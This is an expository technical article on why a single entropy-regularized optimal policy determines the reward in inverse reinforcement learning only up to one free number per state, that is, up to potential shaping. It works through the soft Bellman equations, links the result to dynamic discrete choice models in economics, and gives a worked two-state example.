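# Why one optimal policy does not identify the reward in entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning

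## The inverse problem and the entropy-regularized agent

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behavior. The agent can be a person, an animal or a program, and the reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behavior that collects as much reward as possible over time.

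Usually many rewards fit the same behavior. Theorists know the exact size of this ambiguity for one widely used model, in which an agent maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Even an observer who knows the agent's behavior and surroundings perfectly can determine the reward only up to one free number for each state the agent can be in.

### Who wants the reward, and since when

An agent's behavior is enough to copy it in its current environment, but some other tasks require knowing its reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives examples. A marketing analyst has records of purchases and redeemed coupons and wants to predict how customers will respond to a new offer. A health economist observes physicians' treatment choices and wants to know how they trade risk against benefit. An engineer records expert drivers and wants a reward that a learning algorithm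 can maximize.

The analyst is asking about circumstances outside the record, which is the usual reason for preferring a reward to a description of behavior. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this reason to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of economic forecasting. People's decision rules change when the regulations around them change, so a model fitted to the old decision rules breaks down when a regulator uses it to judge a new regulation. The hope is that what people want stays the same when regulations change. To predict behavior under a new regulation, the analyst may need the agents' actual reward rather than any reward that fits their old behavior.

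In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed an early version of the inverse problem when he asked which quadratic cost functions make a given control law optimal for a linear system. Economists studied related problems in the 1970s, first for choices with immediate outcomes and then, in Thomas Sargent's 1978 work on labor demand, for choices with effects over time. Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 1998 and noted that it was ill-posed.

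Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterized the set of all rewards for which a given behavior is optimal. The set is large, a problem they called "degeneracy", and it always contains the constant reward, under which any behavior is optimal. As a heuristic, they chose a reward from the set that separates the observed behavior as widely as possible from the alternatives, which turns the search into a linear program. But nothing in the behavior itself favors that reward over the others in the set.

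Ng and Russell's agent was an exact maximizer. Such an agent typically chooses a single action in each situation, so an observer learns which action was best but very little about how much better it was than the others. An agent that randomizes reveals more, because the frequencies of its choices carry information about how close the alternatives were in value.

### A decision process and a bonus for randomness

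The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s,a), and moves to a new state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor with 0 ≤ γ < 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that it takes action a in state s. We assume that there are finitely many states and actions.

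*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), for example, models the decisions of Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. In a simplified version, the state is the condition of an engine, fresh or worn, and the actions are to keep the engine or replace it. Replacing it costs money now and provides a fresh engine in the next period.

Entropy measures how random a choice is. For a policy in state s it is

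H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

It is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and it is largest when all actions are equally likely. For two actions that maximum is log 2, about 0.69. An entropy-regularized agent chooses its policy to maximize

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + λ H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ],

the expected discounted sum of reward and λ times entropy. The regularization weight λ, a positive number, is the price of randomness in units of reward. Many papers call it the temperature. (The notation in this literature is a trap. Kang writes β for the discount factor; in other papers β is the temperature, or its inverse.)

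### The soft Bellman equations

Let V(s) be the most the agent can expect from state s onward, counting discounted reward and entropy bonuses together. Let Q(s,a) be the most it can expect if its first action is a:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s') | s,a].

These are the soft value and the soft Q-value. Q has no entropy bonus for the first step, since the first action is already fixed.

Given the Q-values, the agent faces a one-step problem in each state. It chooses probabilities m(a), which must sum to 1, to maximize

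Σₐ m(a) Q(s,a) − λ Σₐ m(a) log m(a).

The first sum pulls all the probability toward the best action and the second spreads it out. Attach a multiplier η to the constraint, differentiate with respect to m(a), and set the result to zero: Q(s,a) − λ log m(a) − λ − η = 0. So log m(a) equals Q(s,a)/λ minus a number that is the same for every action. The requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 fixes that number, and the best m is

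π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ), with the sum over all actions b.

This is the softmax rule. Putting it back into the one-step objective gives the value of the state, and the value in turn gives a shorter form of the policy:

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

The equations for Q and V together are the soft Bellman equations. In the ordinary Bellman equation, V(s) is the largest of the Q-values. Here V(s) is a smoothed maximum, which is at least the largest Q-value and exceeds it by at most λ times the log of the number of actions.

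If a state has two actions with Q-values of 2 and 1, and λ = 1, the soft value is log(e² + e), about 2.31, and the agent picks the better action with probability exp(2 − 2.31), about 73%. Its average Q-value is 1.73, lower than the 2 it would get by always picking that action, but an entropy bonus of 0.58 brings the total to 2.31.

For any reward, these equations have exactly one solution. Suppose two candidate value functions differ by at most d in every state. After one pass through the equations, they differ by at most γd, because the smoothed maximum changes by at most the largest change in its inputs. Since γ < 1, repeated passes shrink the difference toward zero. In the forward problem, from reward to policy, each reward therefore gives exactly one policy, and every action in it has positive probability.

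The last formula also contains the relation on which the inverse problem turns. Take logs:

λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The right-hand side is the soft advantage of the action, which is the soft value of taking that action first minus the soft value of the state. It is never positive because probabilities do not exceed 1. An observer who knows π and λ can compute it for every state and action without knowing the reward.

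### Taste shocks in place of an entropy bonus

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice, the estimation of preferences from sequences of choices among a few options, explain the variation in a bus superintendent's decisions without supposing that the superintendent enjoys randomness. In their models, the reward for action a on each occasion is r(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a shock that the agent sees before choosing and the analyst never sees. For example, a mechanic may be free that day, which makes replacement a little cheaper. The agent always takes the best action given the shocks, but the choices look random to an analyst who sees only the engine's condition.

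Researchers usually assume that the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped with a longer right tail. A Gumbel variable with location m and scale λ falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−(x − m)/λ)). If the shocks have mean zero and their scale equals the regularization weight, the two models give identical choice probabilities.

The two agents match because the maximum of independent Gumbel variables with the same scale is also Gumbel. In state s, the agent with shocks picks the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a), where Q now includes the expected value of future shocks. Since the shocks are independent, the probability that all of these sums fall below x is a product of Gumbel probabilities. The inner exponentials add up in that product, so the largest sum has a Gumbel distribution with scale λ. If the shocks have mean zero, the mean of this distribution is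 λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), which is the soft value. A standard integral shows that the probability of a particular action having the largest sum is given by the softmax rule. Both agents therefore obey the same equations, and since those equations have only one solution, the agents have the same Q-values and policy.

Kang proves this for λ = 1, and Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2022) use the same unit-scale case in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*. *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023), which applies the economists' model to reinforcement learning, states the general version as a lemma, with shocks of any scale and an entropy weight equal to that scale. Kang also shows that a nonzero mean for the shocks adds the same constant to every Q-value and so doesn't change the choices.

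The other assumptions matter more. The shocks must add to the reward, be independent across actions and dates, and affect the next state only through the action taken. A month-long shortage of mechanics would violate independence across dates. The economist Daniel McFadden proved in 1972 that, under conditions like these, softmax choice probabilities require Gumbel shocks, and later work established this for any set of three or more actions.

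Zeng and colleagues describe another agent that behaves the same way, one that incurs a penalty for processing information. The penalty grows as the agent's policy moves away from a default of choosing uniformly at random. With this default, the penalty equals a constant minus the entropy, so minimizing it is the same as maximizing the entropy bonus. Data on states and actions cannot distinguish these agents, so any result about identifying r that is proved for one also holds for the others. Economists and machine-learning researchers have in effect been working on the same problem. Accordingly, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, develop a single statistical theory for the entropy and shock models.

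### The inverse problem with perfect information

Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the policy π, the transition probabilities P, the discount factor γ and the weight λ exactly, and knows that the agent is optimal for the regularized objective. The reward r is the only unknown. A real observer would also have to estimate the policy from a finite log of states and actions.

An observer with unlimited data from one environment could learn π and P exactly, so treating them as known is a mild idealization. An entropy-regularized agent takes every action with positive probability. If some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, a long enough record contains every state-action pair arbitrarily many times. The share of visits to s in which the agent took a converges to π(a|s), and the share of those occasions on which s' came next converges to P(s'|s,a). Knowledge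 of γ and λ is simply an assumption. van der Laan and colleagues also take γ as known, and they set λ to 1 because choices alone do not separate the scale of the reward from the temperature.

In this setup, the observer can fail to recover the reward in two ways. The first is having too little data, which makes the estimated policy noisy, along with any reward computed from it. More data reduces this error. The second is a failure of identification. If two different rewards lead to the same policy in the same environment, they also produce the same distribution of data, so the observer cannot tell them apart with a larger sample or a better estimator.

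The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the observed policy is optimal, given P, γ and λ. The reward is *identified* if this set has a single member, and *identified up to a constant* if its members differ only by a constant added in every state and for every action. Without further assumptions, the reward can be identified at best up to a constant. Adding c to every reward raises every V and Q by c/(1 − γ), so their differences and the policy stay the same. The unknown constant is mostly harmless, like the choice of zero on a temperature scale.

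*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives bounds on how fast an estimated reward converges as data accumulates, but the estimate converges to one member of the feasible set, chosen by a least-squares criterion, which need not be the agent's actual reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in continuous problems, the agent's behavior also places no constraint on rewards in places that the optimal policy reaches with probability zero. In the finite problem, with every state reachable, there are no such places.

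What remains is a question about one equation. Substituting the definition of Q into the formula for the soft advantage gives

λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s') | s,a] − V(s).

The observer knows the left-hand side, γ and the probabilities inside the expectation, but neither r nor V. In the bus engine example, suppose that the superintendent replaces worn engines exactly half the time, that a replaced engine is fresh at the next step and that a kept worn engine stays worn. Equal probabilities mean equal Q-values, so the extra cost of replacing now must equal the discounted advantage of having a fresh engine at the next step. With γ = 0.9, replacing costs 0.9 more than keeping if a fresh engine is worth 1 more than a worn one, and 1.8 more if it is worth 2 more. With more maintenance logs, the observer could estimate the 50% more precisely but still couldn't determine the cost.

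## The set of rewards that explain one policy

The equation for the soft advantage contains two unknown functions, the reward and the soft value. Solved for the reward, it becomes

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s') | s,a].

Every feasible reward therefore has this form, where V is the soft value the agent would have under that reward. An observer who knew V could compute r directly. If V is unknown, the size of the feasible set depends on how many functions V are compatible with the policy.

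All of them are. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues starts from any policy π that gives every action positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. For each such v, exactly one reward makes π the optimal regularized policy and v the soft value:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s'), with the sum over all next states s'.

An observer could pick the numbers v(s) by rolling dice and would still end up with a reward that fits the policy perfectly.

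### The proof

Pick v, define r by the formula, and let V be the soft value of an agent that faces this reward. The task is to show that V = v, because the policy then follows in one line. V satisfies the soft Bellman equation

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp( (r(s,a) + γ E[V(s') | s,a]) / λ ).

Now substitute the formula for r. The term λ log π(a|s) turns into a factor π(a|s) in front of the exponential, and v(s), which is the same for every action, comes out of the logarithm. Write g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ for the gap between the two functions. The equation becomes

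exp(g(s)) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp( γ E[g(s') | s,a] ).

If g is zero everywhere, both sides equal 1, so g = 0 is a solution. The rest of the proof shows that it is the only one.

Cao and colleagues use Jensen's inequality twice. For a convex function such as the exponential, the inequality states that the average of the function is at least as large as the function of the average. Take a state s₁ where g is smallest. The right-hand side of the equation is an average of exponentials over actions, so

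exp(g(s₁)) ≥ exp( γ Σₐ π(a|s₁) E[g(s') | s₁,a] ).

The exponent on the right is γ times a weighted average of values of g, so it is at least γ min g. Hence min g ≥ γ min g, or (1 − γ) min g ≥ 0. Since γ < 1, it follows that min g ≥ 0.

Next take a state s₂ where g is largest, and apply Jensen's inequality to the average over next states inside each exponential:

exp(g(s₂)) ≤ Σₐ π(a|s₂) E[exp(γ g(s')) | s₂,a] ≤ exp(γ max g).

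So max g ≤ γ max g, and because γ < 1, max g ≤ 0. Since min g ≥ 0 as well, g is zero everywhere, which means V = v. The Q-value is then r(s,a) + γ E[v(s') | s,a] = λ log π(a|s) + v(s), and the softmax rule gives exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ) = π(a|s), as required.

With γ = 1, both steps would fail because they would reduce to min g ≥ min g and max g ≤ max g. Any constant g would then solve the equation.

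Jensen's inequality is convenient here but not essential. For every action, the expected value of g at the next state lies between min g and max g, so the equation for g gives γ min g ≤ g(s) ≤ γ max g in every state. Another shortcut is to use the fact that v solves the soft Bellman equations for the reward r and that these equations have only one solution.

### How much of the reward stays free

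With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy also consists of nk numbers, but the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so only n(k − 1) of them are independent. The reward therefore has nk − n(k − 1) = n more independent numbers than the policy, one per state.

Cao and colleagues offer this count of unknowns and observations as the intuition behind their theorem. The theorem confirms the count, although such counts can be wrong when some of the equations are redundant. Different functions v give different rewards, because each reward has only one soft value function. The feasible set is therefore a flat n-dimensional surface in the nk-dimensional space of all rewards.

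A problem with 100 states and 5 actions has 500 unknown reward values, but the optimal policy provides only 400 independent equations for them. With k actions, the undetermined share is 1/k, so it is largest when the agent has only two actions. In Rust's problem of whether to keep or replace an engine, half of the reward is therefore undetermined. Adding states doesn't reduce this share, because each state adds its own unknown. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the result to continuous spaces, where an entire function of the state is undetermined.

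One of the n free directions only adds the same constant to every reward, which is harmless. The other n − 1 change the rewards of different states and actions relative to each other.

The simplest choice is v = 0, which gives the log-policy reward r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s). Apart from an added constant, it is the only feasible reward that an observer can write down without knowing P or γ. Its values are never positive. In each state the agent's average reward is λ Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is −λ times the policy's entropy, so the entropy bonus cancels it exactly. Every state is therefore worth zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer one next state to another. Van der Laan and colleagues show in a lemma that the log-policy reward equals the true reward minus V(s) plus γ E[V(s')], where V is the true soft value.

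### Two states and three rewards

Suppose that the environment has two states, A and B, and two deterministic actions, stay and move. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. In each state, the agent has probability 3/4 of taking the action that leads to B, which is move in A and stay in B. The log-probabilities of its actions are therefore log(3/4) ≈ −0.29 and log(1/4) ≈ −1.39.

Here are three feasible rewards for this policy, with the function v that produces each one:

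| State and action | Probability | v = (0, 0), log-policy | v = (0, 10) | v = (13.86, 15.08), state-only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, stay | 1/4 | −1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |
| A, move | 3/4 | −0.29 | −9.29 | 0 |
| B, stay | 3/4 | −0.29 | 0.71 | 1.22 |
| B, move | 1/4 | −1.39 | 8.61 | 1.22 |

The log-policy reward requires only the two logarithms. The next column uses v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 10. Moving from A to B has reward −0.29 + 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9.29, and moving from B to A has reward −1.39 + 10 − 0.9 × 0 = 8.61. Staying in B has reward −0.29 + 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.71.

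The soft Bellman equations show that this reward explains the behavior exactly, even though the agent moves from A to B three times in four for a reward of −9.29 and usually stays in B when leaving has a reward of 8.61. In A, the Q-value of staying is −1.39 + 0.9 × 0 = −1.39, and the Q-value of moving is −9.29 + 0.9 × 10 = −0.29. Their exponentials are 1/4 and 3/4, which sum to 1, so the soft value of A is log 1 = 0 and the agent moves with probability 3/4. In B, the Q-value of staying is 0.71 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.71, and the Q-value of moving is 8.61 + 0.9 × 0 = 8.61. Before rounding, these are 10 + log(3/4) and 10 + log(1/4). Their exponentials are 3/4 and 1/4 of e¹⁰, so the soft value of B is 10 and the agent stays with probability 3/4.

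The last column comes from requiring that the reward depend only on the state. In A, staying and moving must then have equal rewards, so

log(1/4) − 0.9 v(A) = log(3/4) − 0.9 v(B),

and v(B) − v(A) = (log 3)/0.9 = 1.22. Because the agent heads for B with the same probability from both states, the condition in B turns out to be the same equation. To fix the remaining constant, set the reward in A to zero. Staying in A then requires log(1/4) + 0.1 v(A) = 0, so v(A) = 13.86 and v(B) = 15.08, and the reward in B comes out at 1.22. That it equals the difference in soft values is no coincidence. The same two destinations are open to the agent from either state, so the states differ only in what they pay now.

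These three agents behave identically, though an observer might describe them quite differently. The first is rewarded for choosing the action that leads to B and is indifferent to being there. The second receives a large negative reward on entering B and a large positive reward on leaving. The third receives more reward in B than in A.

The policy still rules out most rewards. For example, it rules out a reward of 1 for moving from A to B and 0 for everything else, even though that reward might seem to suit an agent that favors B. An agent with this reward would have to leave B to earn it again, so once in B it would move more than half the time, rather than a quarter of the time as in this policy. In the formula, the rewards for staying put require v(A) = 13.86 and v(B) = 2.88, but the reward for moving from A requires v(B) = 13.97, so no single v satisfies both.

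The three feasible rewards also give the same difference in total reward between any two plans with the same start, end and length, although the totals themselves vary. For example, an agent that starts in A can be in B two steps later by moving and then staying, or by staying and then moving. Under the log-policy reward, the first plan earns −0.29 + 0.9 × (−0.29) = −0.55 and the second earns −1.39 + 0.9 × (−0.29) = −1.65, a difference of 1.10. With v = (0, 10), the totals are −8.65 and −9.75, and with the state-only reward they are 1.10 and 0. The difference is 1.10 in both cases.

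### Potential shaping

Subtract one feasible reward from another. The log-policy terms cancel, and if the two soft values are v₁ and v₂, what remains is

r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s') | s,a], where Φ = v₁ − v₂.

This is a potential-shaping term with potential Φ. Conversely, adding such a term to a feasible reward replaces v with v + Φ in the formula, so the new reward is also feasible. Two rewards therefore give the same regularized policy, for given P, γ and λ, if and only if they differ by potential shaping. In the example, subtracting the reward with v = (0, 10) from the state-only reward leaves a shaping term with Φ(A) = 13.86 and Φ(B) = 5.08. For the move from A to B, this term equals 13.86 − 0.9 × 5.08 = 9.29, which is the difference between 0 and −9.29 in the table.

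The reward with v = (0, 10) shows why shaping has no effect on behavior. Compared with the log-policy reward, it gives the agent 9 less for entering B, 1 more for each step it stays there, and 10 more when it leaves. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 at the next step is worth exactly as much as 9 now, so these changes neither attract the agent to B nor deter it. If the agent enters B, stays for one step and then leaves, the changes are worth −9 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 0.

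The same cancellation occurs on every path. Along states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted shaping terms are Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁), γΦ(s₁) − γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. The second part of each term cancels the first part of the next, so the total is Φ(s₀). This total depends only on where the agent starts, so the agent receives it whatever it does.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced potential shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* to solve a problem in reward design. Designers often add small intermediate rewards to help a learning algorithm find its way, and sometimes the algorithm learns to collect the intermediate rewards instead of doing the task. A robot that earns a bonus for each step toward a goal and loses nothing for steps away from it can profit by walking back and forth. Ng and colleagues traced well-known bugs of this kind to bonuses that don't come from a potential.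 They proved that shaping with a potential preserves the optimal policy of an ordinary, unregularized agent. They also proved a converse, that any other added reward may change the optimal policy unless the designer knows something more about the environment. (They write the shaping term with the opposite sign, which only replaces Φ by −Φ.)

The converse in the regularized problem is stronger in one respect, because it holds even in a single known environment. Ng and colleagues' designer wants a guarantee that holds in every environment, whereas the observer in inverse reinforcement learning knows the environment, which could in principle allow other changes to the reward. For the regularized agent, potential shaping still accounts for all the rewards that fit. Cao and colleagues point out that it does not when λ = 0 and the environment is fixed.

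### Immediate reward and future value

The formula shows how large the ambiguity is but not where it comes from. van der Laan and colleagues trace it to the softmax rule, in which only differences between Q-values matter. Raising every Q-value in a state by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. For two actions a and b in the same state, the observer can therefore learn

λ log( π(a|s)/π(b|s) ) = r(s,a) − r(s,b) + γ ( E[V(s') | s,a] − E[V(s') | s,b] ).

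The left-hand side is computed from the policy. The right-hand side is the difference in immediate reward plus the difference in the value of what follows. The observer sees only this sum, so they cannot tell whether the agent favors an action for its immediate reward or for the value of what follows.

In state A of the example, the differences in immediate reward and future value add up to log 3 ≈ 1.10 in favor of moving. Under the log-policy reward, the whole 1.10 is immediate reward. Under the reward with v = (0, 10), moving gives 7.90 less immediate reward but 9 more future value. Under the state-only reward, the actions give the same immediate reward, so the whole 1.10 comes from future value.

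With a positive discount factor, the free numbers can change how the rewards of two actions in the same state compare, because each action's reward depends on the free numbers of the states it leads to. In the example, the difference in reward between moving and staying in A is 1.10 − 0.9 (v(B) − v(A)), which can be any number, positive or negative, depending on v. If γ were zero, the future terms would vanish, and the observer would know how the rewards of the actions in each state compare and lack only a baseline for the state.

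The policy determines the difference in reward between two actions when both have the same effect on the next state. The future terms then cancel, and the difference is λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) for every feasible reward. For example, if a driver's choice of radio station doesn't affect where the car goes, an observer could learn from it how much more the driver enjoys one station than another. But an observer who sees the driver choose between two roads learns only the combined appeal of a road and its destination.

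Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the soft Q-function completely determines a reward of the form r(s,a). The smoothed maximum of the Q-values in each state gives V(s), and subtracting γ E[V(s') | s,a] from Q(s,a) gives r(s,a). The policy gives only Q(s,a) − V(s), so an observer who knows only the policy is missing V(s), exactly one number for each of the n states.

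### The earlier result in economics

Economists found this ambiguity well before Cao and colleagues did. As Arcidiacono and Miller (2013) recount in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels*, Rust showed in 1994 that a broad class of changes to the reward leaves an infinite-horizon agent's choices unchanged. He did not determine exactly which rewards produce the same choices.

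Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out the exact degree of the ambiguity for an agent that makes choices in two periods. Their agent has taste shocks instead of an entropy bonus, and the shocks need not follow a Gumbel distribution. They build on a 1993 result by Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller that, if the analyst knows the distribution of the shocks, the choice probabilities in a state determine the difference between each alternative's value and that of a reference alternative. For Gumbel shocks, this difference is λ times the log of the ratio of the two alternatives' probabilities.

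By Magnac and Thesmar's Proposition 2, if the analyst assumes a discount factor, a shock distribution, and the agent's preferences for the reference alternative, exactly one set of rewards for the other alternatives fits the data. The preferences for the reference alternative are its immediate reward in each first-period state and its value in each second-period state. Any other set of assumptions fits equally well, with its own set of rewards, so the analyst cannot tell from the data which assumptions are true.

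If γ and the shock distribution are known, the only remaining assumptions are the rewards of the reference action, one number per state in each period. Cao and colleagues also have one free number per state, but they use the soft value. With an infinite horizon, an observer can convert one description into the other. If the reward of one reference action is fixed in every state, the formula in Theorem 1 becomes n linear equations in the n numbers v(s), which have exactly one solution because γ < 1. Arcidiacono and Miller prove a version of this for general shock distributions. Given any model of the agent and any choice of rewards for one action in each state, they construct a model with those rewards that produces the same choices.

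Magnac and Thesmar also show that an analyst can recover the difference in value between two plans without assuming anything about the reference alternative. In the first plan, the agent takes some alternative now, takes the reference alternative in the next period, and then chooses optimally. In the second, it takes the reference alternative in both periods and then chooses optimally. The difference is the same for all feasible rewards. A similar calculation works in the two-state example, with staying as the reference. Moving from A and then staying in B is worth 2.09 more than staying in A twice under each of the three rewards, including the soft value of the final state.

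Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with the full result that two rewards fit the same choices only if they differ by a potential. The credit is fair in substance, although Magnac and Thesmar state the result in terms of a reference alternative. They prove it for two periods and say the argument extends easily to any finite number. Arcidiacono and Miller are more cautious, because in many data sets the record ends before the agent stops making decisions. The value of each state at the end of the record is then also unknown, and it depends on rewards that the analyst never gets to study.

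For a finite horizon, Cao and colleagues give a formula that makes the connection explicit. If the reward may change from one period to the next, and the observer knows the reward that the agent receives at the end, then

r(t,s,a) = λ log πₜ(a|s) + v(t,s) − γ E[v(t+1,s') | s,a]

is feasible for any v that agrees with the known reward at the end. Over T periods this leaves nT free numbers. With two periods and Gumbel shocks, that is Magnac and Thesmar's case.

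### Rewards that depend on the next state

A reward R(s,a,s') can also depend on the state s' that the agent reaches by taking action a in state s. For example, a taxi driver who heads for the airport earns more if a passenger turns up there. The driver chooses before knowing the outcome, so only the average reward over outcomes affects the choice.

The rewards that explain an entropy-regularized agent's policy are exactly those that differ from R by potential shaping, S'-redistribution, or both (Skalse and colleagues, Theorem 3.3). S'-redistribution is any change to R that preserves the average of R(s,a,s') over next states for each state and action. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with probability 1/2 each, a reward of 5 in both cases is equivalent to a reward of 0 in one and 10 in the other. The reward for transitions that never happen can be anything.

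With n states and k actions, a reward that depends on the state, action and next state consists of n²k numbers, but the policy determines only n(k − 1) combinations of them. In the two-state example, R has eight numbers and the policy determines two combinations, which leaves six numbers free. Four of these are rewards for impossible transitions, such as choosing to move from A but staying in A. The other two are v(A) and v(B).

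Skalse and colleagues prove the same theorem for another model of a noisy agent. A Boltzmann-rational agent computes the Q-values of an ordinary maximizer, with no entropy bonus, and then applies the softmax rule to them. Unlike the entropy-regularized agent, it plans as if it would always act optimally in the future. Its policy still leaves the same one number per state undetermined. This ambiguity arises because choices depend only on differences between Q-values, and those Q-values include future rewards. It does not require the agent to value randomness.

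In terminal states, the task is over and the reward is zero by definition. The potential must also be zero in those states, so they add no free numbers to the count. If the observer has only trajectories, the rewards for any transitions that are unreachable from the starting states are also free.

The freedom to redistribute reward across next states disappears if the observer assumes that the reward has the form r(s,a). Cao and colleagues note that this assumption loses no generality in a fixed environment, because the average of R(s,a,s') over next states is a function of s and a. But if the transition probabilities change, so do the averages, and two rewards R that were equivalent in the old environment can lead to different behavior in the new one.

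## What the regularization weight changes

For any positive λ, the observer lacks the same n numbers, one per state, needed to identify the reward. At λ = 0, the agent maximizes expected reward with no entropy term, and the observer lacks much more information about the reward.

### An agent with no entropy bonus

Without the bonus, V(s) is simply the largest Q-value in state s. An observer who sees the agent take action a learns that Q(s,a) is at least as large as the Q-value of every other action, and learns nothing else. A reward is therefore feasible if some function V satisfies

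r(s,a) + γ E[V(s') | s,a] ≤ V(s) for every state and action,

with equality for the actions that the agent takes.

Ng and Russell stated this condition in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* for rewards that depend only on the state. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, and P_a the matrix when it takes action a everywhere. The value of the policy solves V = r + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹r. The lecture slides by Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the rest in a few lines. The chosen action must have the largest Q-value, and the immediate reward is the same for every action and cancels. What remains is P_πV ≥ P_aV, or

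(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a.

In the two-state example, a maximizer that moves from A and stays in B satisfies this condition exactly when r(B) ≥ r(A), so the observer learns only that inequality. For the entropy-regularized agent with λ = 1, the same assumption of a state-only reward gave r(B) − r(A) = 1.22.

The feasible rewards form a cone, since doubling a feasible reward or adding two of them gives another feasible reward. It contains every constant reward, as well as the reward that assigns 1 to the agent's chosen action in each state and 0 to everything else. Other positive values for the chosen actions also work, but only if they are not too unequal. Cao and colleagues suggest that any positive values would do, but if moving from A earned 100 and staying in B earned 1, a maximizer would leave B to collect the 100 again.

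To see how large the cone is, call the amount by which an action falls short of equality its slack. Then

r(s,a) = −slack(s,a) + V(s) − γ E[V(s') | s,a].

This is the formula from Theorem 1 with −slack in place of λ log π(a|s). V is still arbitrary, but now the slack of each action the agent doesn't take can also be any nonnegative number. If the agent takes one action per state, there are n free values and n(k − 1) free slacks, so the cone has all nk dimensions of the reward space. In the problem with 100 states and 5 actions, the unregularized policy gives only 400 inequalities for the 500 unknowns, whereas the regularized policy gave 400 equations.

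Skalse and colleagues describe the same ambiguity as a set of changes to the reward, which they call optimality-preserving transformations. A change belongs to this set if the new reward satisfies the inequality above with some function Ψ in place of V, and equality holds exactly for the actions that were optimal under the old reward. They assume that the agent takes every optimal action with positive probability. An observer can then infer that the actions the agent avoids are strictly worse, which rules out constant rewards unless the agent uses every action. The gain is small, because the avoided actions may still be worse by any positive amount.

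### How entropy turns inequalities into equations

In each state, the agent chooses action probabilities m(a) to maximize Σₐ m(a) Q(s,a) − λ Σₐ m(a) log m(a). When λ = 0, only the first sum is left, so the agent puts all the probability on its best action. Many different Q-values then lead to the same behavior.

With λ above zero, the second sum matters most near zero probability. The derivative of −λ m log m is −λ(log m + 1), which grows without limit as m approaches zero. A tiny amount of probability on even a terrible action therefore earns more in entropy than it costs in reward, so the agent uses every action. For any two actions, the softmax rule then gives

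λ log( π(a|s)/π(b|s) ) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

With entropy regularization, each inequality becomes an equation. The slack of an action, which could previously be any non-negative number, now equals −λ log π(a|s), which the observer can calculate.

This works for any positive λ, however small. With the state-only reward from the example, 0 in A and 1.22 in B, the soft values of A and B differ by exactly the difference in reward at every λ, so heading for B is always better than heading for A by 0.9 × 1.22 = 1.10, or log 3. The agent takes the worse action with probability 1/(1 + 3^(1/λ)), which is 1/4 at λ = 1, 1/10 at λ = 0.5 and 1/59,050 at λ = 0.1. An observer who knows any of these probabilities exactly can work back to 1.10. At λ = 0 the probability is zero whatever the size of the gap, so the observer can tell only which action is better. The agent's behavior changes smoothly as λ goes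 to zero, but the dimension of the feasible set jumps from n to nk at λ = 0.

### Noise that depends on the values

A policy can be random without revealing how much better one action is than another. An epsilon-greedy agent, common in reinforcement learning, takes its best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly from all k actions. Like an entropy-regularized agent, it uses every action, but it takes each inferior one with probability ε/k, whether that action is slightly worse or disastrous. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) exclude such agents from their results because the agents' policies show which action is best but not by how much. An observer who knows about the noise can subtract it, but this leaves only the greedy policy and its cone of inequalities.

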